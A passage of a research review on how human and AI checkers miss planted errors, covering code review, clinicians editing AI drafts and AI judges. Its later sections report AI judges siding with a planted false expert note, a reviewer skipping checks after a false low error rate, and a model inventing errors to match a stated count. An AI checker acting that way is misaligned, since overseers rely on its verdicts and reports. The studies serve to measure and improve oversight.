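Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked instead at whether developers soon had to fix files that reviewers had approved. Of 756,814 files that developers changed again in the next pull request, the share involved in a bug fix rose from 56.7% for files in first position to 61.5% for those in thirtieth. This is weak evidence that reviewers miss more bugs in later files. Only very large pull requests have a thirtieth file, and large ones had a high rate of bug fixes overall, so the rise may reflect pull request size rather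 than file order.

Reviewers also paid less attention to each file in larger pull requests. Each additional file lowered the odds that a given file would receive a comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, a file in a ten-file change has about half the odds of a file in a two-file change.

Fregnan and colleagues also ran an experiment, which is better evidence because they knew where the bugs were. They asked 106 developers to review five short files, without mentioning that the first and last each contained a bug. One bug denied customers a discount that the documentation promised, and the other overcharged for shipping to the UK. For about half the developers, the researchers swapped the first and last files.

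When the discount bug was in the first file, 34 of 56 developers (61%) found it, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it was in the last. The odds of finding it were 64% lower in the last file, which Rahman and colleagues misquote as a 64% higher likelihood of detection in the first. For the shipping bug, the rates were 52% in the first file and 43% in the last, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

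Fregnan and colleagues report an effect of file position for one bug and none for the other. But every developer had one bug in the first file and one in the last, so the results for the two bugs can reasonably be combined. Of the 50 developers who found exactly one bug, 34 found the one in the first file and 16 the one in the last. If position made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time. The difference in effect between the two bugs could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that position matters only for some errors.

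Developers had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Most evidently reached the last file but gave it less time, unlike Dewis's participants, who turned nearly every cube in a much shorter task. The developers didn't seem to realise that position had affected them. Nearly three-quarters said it had made no difference to whether they found the discount bug.

Fregnan and colleagues considered whether finding one bug had led developers to stop looking for the other, as hypothesis (a) predicts. Twenty-six developers found both, close to the 24.5 expected if finding one had no bearing on finding the other. The researchers took this as evidence that neither find influenced the other. However, good reviewers should find both bugs more often than chance predicts, as the best of Schroter's reviewers apparently did with their planted errors. Finding one bug may have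 interfered with finding the other and cancelled out the advantage of skill, or these developers may not have differed much in skill.

The lower detection in the last file fits hypothesis (b), but it has several other possible causes. By the time developers reached that file, they had read one file with a planted bug and usually three without, had worked for perhaps half an hour, and were nearly finished. This was true whichever bug came last, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the sound code made them less careful or they were just tired and keen to finish.

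## People checking AI output: experiments, surveys and cases

More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help clinicians with their inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The AI drafts a reply to a patient, and a physician edits and sends it. Like the analyst, the physician finds that most of what she reads is sound, and the occasional error does harm only if she fails to correct it.

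### Four faulty drafts among 18

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area each reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. One misspelled a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

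According to epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to correct each of the four errors. On average, they missed two-thirds of the errors, and only one physician corrected all four.

Contrary to hypothesis (c), these physicians had not stopped before they reached the errors. Medical Economics reports that 35% to 45% of them sent the faulty drafts without any edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least four physicians in 20 must have edited each faulty draft but left the error in. They either didn't compare the draft with what the patient had written and what they themselves knew, or didn't recognise the problem.

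Biro's group suggested that the sound drafts were partly to blame, because reviewing mostly sound drafts "may have resulted in vigilance decrement". That is close to hypothesis (b), that confirming accurate claims lowers detection. But the experiment can't test it, because every physician saw the same mix of 14 sound drafts and four faulty ones, and nobody saw the ketoacidosis draft alone or among mostly faulty drafts. No comparison group answered the messages without drafts either, so we don't know how many physicians would have overlooked the blood clot anyway.

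A miss rate of two-thirds isn't unusual, since Schroter's peer reviewers missed about the same share of errors in papers full of them. Errors weren't very rare in Biro's simulation either, as 22% of the drafts had one.

After the task, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Physicians who missed most of the errors would have seen little reason to doubt the AI or its drafts.

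### Experts judging an AI judge

Biro's results don't show how often the physicians changed something that was already correct. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured false alarms as well as misses. EduPanel is an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on ten of these qualities themselves. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but didn't mention the planted errors.

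An expert counted as catching a planted error if she rated her agreement with it 1 or 2 out of 5. By this standard, the experts caught 44% of the 26 usable planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught larger errors more often.

| Size of the planted error | Caught |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% |
| 3 points | 41% |
| 4 points | 55% |

A rough estimate using the bell-curve model from the research on rare targets suggests that the experts missed errors mainly because they had trouble telling them from correct scores, rather than because they were reluctant to object. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct scores, which in the model means the errors seemed only about 1.1 standard deviations more suspicious than correct scores. An expert who set her threshold for objecting midway between the two would have caught 71% of the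 errors but also flagged 29% of the correct scores. The difficulty is understandable for a matter of judgement such as pacing, on which the experts also disagreed with one another. The analyst, by contrast, can settle the question of online sales by checking an annual report.

With a 10% false-alarm rate, a larger share of flags are wrong when errors are rarer. About a quarter of the scores in this comparison were planted errors, and roughly 59% of the experts' flags were right. If one score in 20 had been wrong, as in the grocery brief, only 19% of their flags would have been right at the same hit and false-alarm rates.

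The experts scored the videos before they saw the AI's scores. They then revised their own scores on 21% of the occasions when the AI's score was a planted error, and on 17% of those when it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their ratings. This is mostly not a failure at reporting, the last of the four steps, because an expert who noticed that the AI was wrong was right to leave her own score alone.

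Having a prior score also limited the effect of errors that the experts didn't notice. They gave 312 ratings on items with planted errors, and moved only about 11 of them towards the planted score and away from the right one. The analyst has no figure of her own for online sales before she reads the brief, so if she misses the false 18%, it goes into the loan decision.

### The same wrong grade under two labels

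Some checkers trust an AI system, or distrust it, before they have seen any of its work. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, isolated the effect of this prior attitude by showing each of 1,339 Greek teachers a single student exercise with a wrong grade. The grade was always 5 out of 10, but some teachers saw an exercise that deserved an 8 and others saw one that deserved a 2. The researchers randomly assigned teachers to be told that the grade came from a human colleague or from an AI system. A list beside the exercise marked each of its five answers as correct or incorrect, so the fair grade was easy to work out.

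The teachers then gave their own grades. When the suggested grade was too harsh, their grades were on average 1.4 points away from the fair grade if they thought a colleague had suggested it, and 1.6 points away if they thought an AI system had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label widened this gap by 0.3 points, or 22%, compared with about 14% before adjustment. When the suggested grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

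The label mattered less than the wrong suggested grade. That grade was three points off, and under every label the teachers' own grades were off by about half that or more, even though the answers were already marked for them.

Goulas and colleagues have weak grounds for attributing much of the label's effect to teachers seeing the AI grader as competent. Teachers rated the AI's ability lower than the human colleague's in both the harsh and the lenient case, and they gave these ratings only after grading the exercise.

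Each teacher saw only one exercise, so a run of accurate grades could not have made her less careful. The experiment therefore shows that people can defer to a wrong AI output without first seeing accurate ones. In Biro's simulation, too, some of the misses could have come from attitudes the physicians already held.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data. People were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if they had more favourable attitudes to AI or if corrections took extra effort. The finding about effort matters for the analyst, who can accept the 18% without doing any work but may have to find the right figure and rewrite a paragraph to reject it.

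### Varying the AI's record before the error

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) varied how many errors people saw an AI tool make, but measured whether they wanted to use it afterwards. In their experiment, 577 US adults watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success.

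| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Bid that the record would justify |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

The last column shows the average winnings of someone who expects the tool to keep succeeding at the rate she has seen. Bids fell by six cents when the tool's record would have justified a fall of 20, so people responded to errors in the right direction but weakly. This may be partly because they had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves, and some may have doubted their own skill more than the tool's.

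This experiment measured trust, which is only one of the things that could affect detection. The researchers showed participants which diagrams had failed, so nobody had to find an error. Someone can also be keen to use a tool and still check its work.

*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) measured how well people corrected errors. They showed participants blurred photographs in which a supposed AI system had drawn a box around a face. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place.

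In one of their two experiments, 354 people worked through 40 photographs in which the box was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time, depending on their group. Everyone then saw the same 40 new photographs, with 60% of the boxes right. The people who had seen the most accurate boxes corrected the wrong ones at least as well as the others did. Their corrected boxes covered an average of 70% of the face, compared with 69% and 68% in the other two groups. If a good record makes people careless, they should have done worst. However, the researchers had told everyone that the model had been updated between the two sessions, which was a good reason to disregard its record.

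The other experiment had no such break. All 359 participants saw 40 photographs with 60% of the boxes right, but the errors came mostly in the first half for some people, mostly in the second half for others, and at a steady rate for a third group. The order made a small difference on photographs where the face was hard to see. When the box was wrong, people's final choice overlapped with it by 19% if they had seen most of the errors early, and by 24% if they had seen them late or at a steady rate. Early errors seem to have made people slightly more sceptical, but early accuracy did not make them more trusting than people who saw errors at a steady rate.

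Pesenti and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study by Nourani and colleagues (2021), in which people who saw an AI system succeed early on relied on it too much and made more mistakes. Those participants chose which items to inspect and couldn't correct the system's output, so they were not checking output the way the analyst does.

The face-box experiments count against only a mild form of hypothesis (b). Even the best model was wrong one time in five, which means few people can have seen close to 13 correct boxes in a row. The evidence was also visible, though blurred, so nobody had to open a source to find it.

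### Four right answers, then a wrong one

The experiment closest to the question is in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026). In it, 420 students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability and said how confident they were. Each student then received an AI assistant's advice on five of the questions and could change their answers. On the first four, the assistant argued either for the correct answer every time or for the wrong answer every time. On the fifth, it always argued for the wrong answer, although students' confidence in the correct one averaged 95%.

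The researchers also randomly varied whether students learned the correct answer after each question, and whether they had a conversation with the assistant or read a one-line hint that named an answer without giving reasons.

| Share who switched to the wrong fifth answer | First four answers right | First four answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, correct answers revealed | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, correct answers not revealed | 38% | 48% |
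| Hint, correct answers revealed | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, correct answers not revealed | 19% | 16% |

Jones and colleagues focus on the difference between the two columns. Students who learned the correct answers trusted the good assistant far more than the bad one, 67% against 21% in conversation. Students who didn't learn them showed no significant difference. This is good evidence that people need feedback to tell a reliable assistant from an unreliable one. It is weaker evidence about hypothesis (b), because the students in the right-hand column had just watched the assistant fail four times in a row, and distrust of that record could explain the entire difference. The study had no comparison group that saw the false answer without first seeing the assistant's record.

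The left-hand column gives a more useful comparison. All the students in it received four accurate answers, but only some learned that the answers were accurate. In conversation, 67% of those who learned this then accepted the false answer, compared with 38% of those who did not. With at least 39 students in each group, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. This is the most direct sign so far that confirming accurate claims can lower detection of a false one.

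One reason to be careful with this evidence is that the revealed answers also taught students something about themselves. On two of the first four questions, the student had been confidently wrong and the assistant had argued against her, so she learned that she had made mistakes as well as that the assistant was right. She may have given way on the fifth question because she had lost faith in her own judgement, whereas confirming the number of stores gives the analyst no reason to doubt their own.

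The students also had no source to check, because the researchers told them not to look anything up and excluded those who admitted doing so. Without a source, giving more weight to an adviser who has been right four times out of four is sensible, so the students' mistake was as much bad luck as bad checking. Hypothesis (b) would be more worrying if people with the annual report in front of them compared the figures less carefully.

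The results with hints also suggest a smaller effect. Confirmation raised acceptance of the false answer only from 19% to 25%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A line in a brief is more like a hint than a conversation, since it can't respond to the analyst's doubts.

Two earlier experiments by the same group suggest how confirmation might work. In both, the fifth question was one on which the student had little confidence. In one experiment, 128 students were not told the correct answers, and the assistant's record made almost no difference. The assistant persuaded 90% of students after four right answers, 88% after two right and two wrong, and 89% after four wrong. In the other, 123 students were told the correct answers, and the assistant persuaded 95%, 80% and 61% in the same three conditions.

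Jones and colleagues conclude that people's trust starts high and falls when they see errors. The good assistant did win over more students over time, from 80% in the first conversation to 95% in the fourth. But each percentage is based on only about 20 people, so the rise may be due to chance.

If they are right, the analyst's 13 accurate claims may add little to the trust she already had. Their main effect would be that she never has the surprise of finding an error, which would have made her more careful. A checker who doesn't open the sources misses that surprise too, whether or not the claims are accurate.

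### How much people say they check

Surveys can reach people at their normal work, but they record what people say about their checking. Kelley and colleagues asked US adults in May 2025 whether they check the output of generative AI, and received 890 usable answers. Three-quarters said they check at least sometimes, and 13% said they always do. In a smaller qualitative study, *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% said they always verify what they receive, and 51% said they do so selectively. The gap between 13% and 38% probably reflects who answered and how the researchers asked more than real differences in care.

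A few of Kelley's respondents said that they used to check but had come to trust the AI over time. Hypothesis (c) would look like this across months of use, with a good record leading people to stop checking altogether. Stopping could also be reasonable if the AI is accurate enough for their purposes.

Another 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues point out that this rule fails when errors are hard to spot. It would not have helped with the grocery brief, because 18% is an ordinary share for online sales.

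Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used generative AI at least weekly for documents such as discharge summaries. On average, these users said they checked 70% of the AI's outputs line by line before entering them in a patient's record. The figure refers to whole documents, so it doesn't mean that they checked 70% of the claims in each one.

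Users who trusted the AI more reported checking less (ρ = −0.31). Those who had come across a clinically relevant error reported checking 74% of outputs, compared with 64% among those who had not. This difference could arise because finding an error makes people more careful or because people who check more find more errors, and the survey can't separate the two. Stoiacovici and colleagues also note that they cannot tell complacency from sensible selection, in which experienced users concentrate on the documents most likely to be wrong.

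Self-reports also can't measure missed errors, because people can't report errors they didn't notice. A user who read every line and overlooked a wrong dose would count as a thorough checker.

Direct observation avoids some of these problems. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) reports a user study in which researchers watched how people verified a language model's work while planning data tasks with it. Participants often checked intermediate results early in the session but did so less in the second half, even as their trust in the tool grew. We would expect this pattern if good results led people to stop checking. But the researchers also saw participants tire and rush to finish, as Fregnan's developers may have done by the last file. No comparison group worked for as long with a less reliable tool, so the study doesn't show how much of the decline was due to trust.

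### Errors that got through

Invented references are a familiar kind of embedded fabrication, and one of Kelley's respondents reported receiving some. Kelley and colleagues also cite the 2023 case of a lawyer who used ChatGPT and cited court cases that did not exist. This case shows that a fabrication can reach a court, but not why. The lawyer may have checked several genuine citations and relaxed, or he may have checked none. Such cases also come to light only when somebody looks up the reference. A collection of them can't provide a miss rate, because nobody counts the fabrications that checkers delete or those that no one discovers.

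One error in the EduPanel study is better documented, because the researchers knew who had examined it and what they concluded. A video on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, wrongly placed the copying of DNA in prophase I, a stage of the division, when it happens before the division begins. Nobody had planted this mistake. All 12 experts, scoring the video without the AI's help, accepted the explanation as essentially correct, but EduPanel flagged the error.

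Every human checker missed a false statement in an explanation that otherwise seemed sound. One of the experts commented that they didn't know enough about the subject to judge, which is a simpler explanation for the miss than hypothesis (b). Closer attention would not have helped that expert without a textbook to compare the video with.

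## AI systems as checkers: experiments with planted errors

AI systems already check a lot of AI output, because there is too much of it for people to read. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, observe that when an AI agent finishes a task, another language model increasingly decides whether it succeeded. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, ran a checker built on GPT-5 over 2,500 published AI papers. The checker caught 60% of the 90 mistakes they planted in copies of five papers. Human experts confirmed 83% of the 316 mistakes it flagged in a sample of the published papers.

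Using AI checkers also makes it easier to find out why an error was missed. Software can log every source the checker opens, and each review can start in a new session, so fatigue from earlier reviews can't be the cause.

Long inputs do cause problems, though. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), AI auditors detected planted errors reasonably well in batches of one to ten documents but very poorly in batches of 48, although some documents may never have loaded because the auditors had to fetch each one from the web. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) found that models checking financial documents missed errors most often in the middle and least often at the end, whereas a tired reader would do worst at the end.

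### Nine figures and a stated error rate

The experiment in *Counting the Bandages* closely resembles the analyst's task. Lijo had an AI system draft briefs giving the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies for one quarter, nine figures in all. Each brief was either accurate or contained one planted error, such as a figure with two digits swapped or another company's figure. The companies had filed their accounts too recently for the models to have seen them in training.

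The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of one company's accounts at a time. In its prompt, each lookup counted as three minutes and a missed error as ten hours. Some prompts also included the share of the drafter's briefs that contained an error. Looking up all nine lines counted as 27 minutes, which was worthwhile if the stated error rate was above 4.5% (27 minutes out of 600).

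Lijo first ran 120 reviews in which the stated rate was true. At a stated rate of 2%, three in four reviews made no lookups. At 5%, 54% of reviews checked every line, and at 10% and above, all of them did. Almost no reviews checked only some of the lines.

He then took 40 drafts, 12 of them with a wrong figure, and had the reviewer check each draft under three prompts. One gave the true error rate of 30%. Another gave a false rate of 3%, and the third gave the same false rate with an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified.

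| Error rate in the prompt | Average lookups | Reviews with no lookups | Wrong figures let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (true) | about 9 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 12 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 29 of 40 | 9 of 12 |
| 3%, with a warning | 2.1 | at least 26 of 40 | 7 of 12 |

With the false 3% and no warning, the reviewer made 7.2 fewer lookups per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of all briefs instead of none. Based on the time values in the prompt, it saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to missed errors.

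### Not looking or not recognising

All 16 missed errors came from reviews in which the reviewer never looked up a line that would have exposed the wrong figure. In all 20 reviews where it did look up such a line, it corrected the figure. Of the four steps to catching an error, the reviewer failed at comparing the figure with its source, not at recognising or reporting a mismatch.

As another check, Lijo fixed the number of lookups in separate runs. The reviewer caught 32% of planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine. The reviews that started from the false 3% missed about as many errors as expected given their few lookups.

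The evidence that stating a low error rate doesn't impair recognition is still limited. Of the 20 corrections, 12 came from reviews whose prompts stated the true rate and only eight from reviews whose prompts stated a low one. Eight successes out of eight are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%.

If only 3% of briefs had an error, a full check would have taken 27 minutes and saved an average of 18, so skipping it was sensible. A single lookup would have been slightly better than none, since it would have taken three minutes and saved nearly six. Most of the harm came from the false 3% figure, and the reviewer's response to it was close to the best available.

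The warning didn't help much. In 26 of the 40 reviews that included it, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure. An irrelevant earlier score lowered the ratings seven of eight models gave a text. In the case where the researchers added a warning to disregard that score, the effect did not shrink.

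AI checkers can also investigate and still give the wrong verdict. Brown's group had AI judges assess the work of other AI agents, with tools to run code and inspect files. They then added a false note saying that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. Adding the note reversed up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. In most of the two Claude judges' reversals (67% and 75%), the judge investigated, stated the correct conclusion and then sided with the supposed expert.

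Two differences could explain why Lijo's reviewer failed at an earlier step. The note in Brown's experiment gave a verdict on the item under review, whereas a 3% error rate doesn't identify which briefs are wrong. Brown's judges also had instructions to investigate before deciding, while Lijo's reviewer had a reason to skip lookups because each one had a price. Warnings worked better in Brown's experiment, where a one-line instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts cut the share of overturned verdicts from 18% to 5%.

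### A stated record and a run of verified claims

Lijo's reviewer was told the drafter was reliable before it looked anything up, and it had no memory of other briefs. The analyst who has confirmed 13 claims has gathered her own evidence of the drafter's reliability. The experiment therefore shows how a checker behaves when it expects few errors, but not whether confirming accurate claims creates that expectation.

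Another part of the study offers a little evidence on that. With no information about the drafter, the reviewer checked 20 entirely accurate briefs and looked up every line in all of them. It still looked up the ninth figure after finding eight correct, which counts against the idea that accurate claims make checkers stop before they reach the error, a version of hypothesis (c). The reviews with nine lookups also caught all 25 planted errors, which counts against hypothesis (b), that accurate figures stop a checker from recognising a wrong one. But nine figures is a short run, and the model can reread the results of earlier lookups in the session.

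*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) suggests that earlier acceptances can make an AI checker more lenient. A small language model read four worked examples with verdicts, then judged whether answers to questions about videos matched a reference answer. When three of the four examples ended in "accept", the model accepted 86% of the answers in one dataset and 83% in another. Human judges accepted 56.5% and 63.5% of the same answers. When only one or two examples ended in "accept", the model's acceptance rate was within 2.5 percentage points of the human rate.

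That looks like a higher criterion for calling something wrong. However, the researchers supplied the verdicts, so the model had not confirmed anything itself. Only one set of examples leaned towards acceptance, and it also had a different mix of questions. *Judged in Company* (2026) gives broader evidence that items in the same prompt affect one another. When models graded the same items in new random groups, 11–22% of their decisions changed, though this doesn't show that putting accurate items alongside a false one makes a model more likely to accept it.

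### What might carry over to people

The size of Lijo's effect depends heavily on how many minutes his prompt assigns to a lookup and to a missed error. The true rate of 30% and the false rate of 3% lie on opposite sides of the 4.5% break-even point. If he had understated the error rate as 10%, the reviewer would probably have checked every line and missed nothing, because it did so whenever the true rate was 10% or higher. The switch between checking everything and checking nothing is also consistent with a model that calculates from the numbers it is given. In every review at the 2% rate where it made at most one lookup, the reviewer wrote out the comparison of these times. Few people who check a document know how many minutes a missed error would waste.

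The direction of the effect is more likely to apply to people, because it follows from Lijo's theory for any detection curve and because staff in the Romanian hospital survey who trusted AI more reported checking less of its output. The perfect record of corrections is less likely to carry over, since Dewis's participants missed letters they had already turned into view and Biro's physicians edited faulty drafts without fixing the error.

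The results may not apply to all AI reviewers. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (Yang, 2026) tested six models by telling them how many language errors short passages supposedly contained, then having them look for the errors. When the stated number rose by four, the GPT and Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors, while the two Gemini models reported only 0.1 to 0.2 more. One GPT model reached a false total of six by adding five unfounded errors to the one it had correctly found.

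Lijo's planted errors may also differ from natural ones. He had planned to compare them, but the drafter made no unplanted errors in 140 briefs. Across reviews with one to nine lookups, the reviewer caught 89% of planted figures taken from another company, which appeared twice in the draft, but only 44% to 67% of other kinds of planted error.

### Does a blatant error hide a subtle one?

Lijo's briefs had at most one error, so they can't test hypothesis (a), that finding one error makes a checker more likely to miss another. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing it. The researchers planted 357 errors in 30 recent astrophysics and machine learning papers and gave the papers to a range of AI reviewers. Nearly every altered copy had four errors: one in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one of a more general kind. The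 researchers made each error subtle, clear or blatant, assigning the level independently for each type, so a subtle error could appear beside a blatant one in one copy and beside milder ones in another.

| Most severe of the other errors in the copy | Errors detected |
|---|---|
| Subtle | 47% |
| Clear | 50% |
| Blatant | 45% |

Only the comparison between clear and blatant neighbours had enough data. Detection was 4.9 percentage points lower beside a blatant error than beside a clear one, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 1.2. The difference was not significant, but the interval includes a loss as large as the ten points among Hollingworth's volunteers.

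Whether a neighbouring error is blatant is also a poor proxy for whether the reviewer found it. Averaged over the four types, the more capable reviewers found 41% of subtle errors and 56% of blatant ones in astrophysics, and 51% and 67% in machine learning. A blatant neighbour was thus only about 15 percentage points more likely to be found than a subtle one. If finding one error lowered detection of another by ten points, replacing a subtle neighbour with a blatant one would lower detection by only about 1.5 points, far too little for this test to pick up.

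A better comparison would use copies with a single error, as Berbaum's group did when they showed each chest X-ray with and without an added nodule. Zubeldia and colleagues considered this but would have needed 12 altered copies of each paper instead of three. They estimated that doing this for five papers would cost about as much as their whole astrophysics benchmark, roughly $500.

They also counted the errors each reviewer found in each astrophysics paper. These counts varied almost exactly as much as they would if finding one error did not affect the chance of finding another (a ratio of 1.04). But the reviewers tended to do badly on the same papers, and differences in difficulty between papers could have hidden some interference, as differences in skill could have among Schroter's reviewers.

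The benchmark supports Lijo's finding that AI checkers often miss errors because they don't look. One reviewer, the coding agent Claude Code, could download the papers cited in a manuscript but never did. Another, Skepthical, had a module that always opened the cited paper for the claims it chose to check. When that module missed a citation error, it was usually because it had not chosen to check the claim.

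### How much other reviewers add

A second AI reviewer can help if it misses different errors from the first. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing the text and others by deleting important information. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. General-purpose language models together caught 91, and adding two commercial review tools brought the total to 93.

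Running the same model three times did not uncover further errors. The misses therefore seem to come more from consistent differences in which errors each model detects than from random variation between runs. The systems also miss some of the same errors. If their misses had been independent, the 11 systems together would almost certainly have caught all 100.

All seven errors that every system missed were deletions, such as the removal of a paper's statement that all measures had been reported. Someone who checks a document claim by claim would have the same difficulty, because she can't look up a statement that is missing. An embedded fabrication is present in the text, like the errors Litvak made by changing the text instead of deleting from it, and each of those errors was caught by at least one system.

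Pooling the 11 systems' output produces a long list of 3,641 comments, or about 364 per paper before removing duplicates. Litvak did not measure how many of these were false alarms, and he used a language model to match comments to planted errors, with only spot checks by hand. A person sorting through the list would face the reverse of the analyst's problem, because they would be looking for real errors among many possible false alarms.

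## How to test the question directly

To test whether verifying accurate claims lowers detection of a fabrication, an experiment must vary only how many accurate claims people verify before they reach the fabrication. No published or preregistered experiment appears to have done this with a text. The closest one had engineering students look after a simulated space capsule.

### Five or 20 correct diagnoses

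Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 88 students to supervise the capsule's life-support system. Whenever something broke, an automated aid named the fault, and the student could open on-screen gauges to check the diagnosis before accepting the repair. The aid gave half the students five correct diagnoses before a false one, and the other half 20. Half of each group had also seen the aid make a mistake at the start of the session.

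| Students who followed the false diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake at the start | 6 of 22 (27%) | 3 of 22 (14%) |
| A mistake at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 (9%) |

If confirming accurate claims makes a checker more likely to miss an error she reaches, as hypothesis (b) holds, the right-hand column should show more failures. It shows fewer among students who had seen no earlier mistake, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The groups were small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 37 percentage points fewer failures after the longer run to about ten points more.

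A long run of correct diagnoses didn't make students check much less. Students who had seen no early mistake opened 92% of the gauges they needed, and this rate didn't decline significantly over the 20 faults.

The early mistake had a clearer effect. Two of the 44 students who had seen an early mistake followed the later false diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. This is the opposite of what satisfaction of search predicts, and it supports the idea that an error makes a checker suspicious. However, students learned about the early mistake even if they hadn't caught it, because a warning light stayed red after a wrong repair.

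Manzey and colleagues also stopped the simulation right after the critical decision and asked students what they had seen. Of the 11 who followed the false diagnosis, six had not opened all the gauges they needed. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what the gauges showed. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was far below normal. The researchers call this "looking-but-not-seeing".

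The two conditions differ in more than the number of correct diagnoses. Students in the longer condition had worked for two hours instead of 30 minutes, so they may have been more tired. They had also had four times as much practice with the aid, which could have hidden a loss of care. In addition, no group saw the false diagnosis without first seeing a run of correct ones.

Other studies of long runs measure people's expectations rather than detection. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 people identical sequences of outcomes that supposedly came from an AI model, a human forecaster or a random device. According to the registry entry, *Belief reactions to sequential AI predictions*, each person saw 24 sequences of eight outcomes and chose whether to rely on the ninth being correct. A better record raised expectations most when people thought it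 belonged to a human. Expectation is the most likely cause of any effect under hypothesis (b), so a weaker response to an AI model's record would be mildly reassuring.

### Changing the order and not the page

The grocery brief has 20 claims, and the false 18% figure is the fourteenth. An experimenter could vary how many accurate claims come first by moving the fabrication or lengthening the brief, but each would introduce a confound. Moving the fabrication would mix the effect of verified claims with any effect of its position. Lengthening the brief would make even a perfect checker more likely to miss the error if they had time for only a few claims. In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) calculate how often a text with two false claims passes a flawless check of five claims chosen at random. It passes 22% of the time if it has ten claims and 88% if it has 80.

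A better method is to keep the page the same and vary the order in which people check its claims. Software shows one claim at a time in its usual place and blurs the rest. Some participants check claim 14, the fabricated one, before any other. Others first verify five accurate claims, or 15 (the 13 above claim 14 and two of the six below it). Each claim links to the relevant page of the annual report, so participants who have already verified 15 claims don't benefit from having learned where to find things in the report.

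The software has to set the order because checkers who choose for themselves may go straight to the suspicious claims. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo allowed his AI reviewer a single lookup, and the reviewer chose a line that exposed the error about twice as often as a random lookup would have.

### What each control removes

If each check takes three minutes, someone who verifies 15 claims reaches the fabrication after 45 minutes, while someone who starts with claim 14 is still fresh. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996) suggests that this difference in time could matter. More participants caught the one failure when it came in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than when it came in the last ten. The same was true even in a simple vigilance task, where trust in automation is an unlikely cause.

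Every participant should complete 15 tasks of about equal length before claim 14. Those who verify fewer than 15 claims make up the difference by looking up figures in another company's annual report. These lookups are about as tiring as checking the brief and give similar practice, but they provide no evidence about how reliable the brief's author is.

| Group | Before claim 14 | What the comparison shows |
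|---|---|---|
| 0 verified | 15 unrelated lookups | Baseline for the other groups |
| 5 verified | 10 unrelated lookups, then 5 accurate claims | Whether a short run is enough to matter |
| 15 verified | 15 accurate claims | Against the baseline, the effect of verified claims |
| 15 read | 15 unrelated lookups, with one accurate claim to read before each | Against 15 verified, the effect of verifying and not just reading |
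| Obvious error | 14 accurate claims and one obviously false one | Against 15 verified, the effect of an early error |
| Fresh start | Nothing | Against the baseline, the effect of tiredness and practice |

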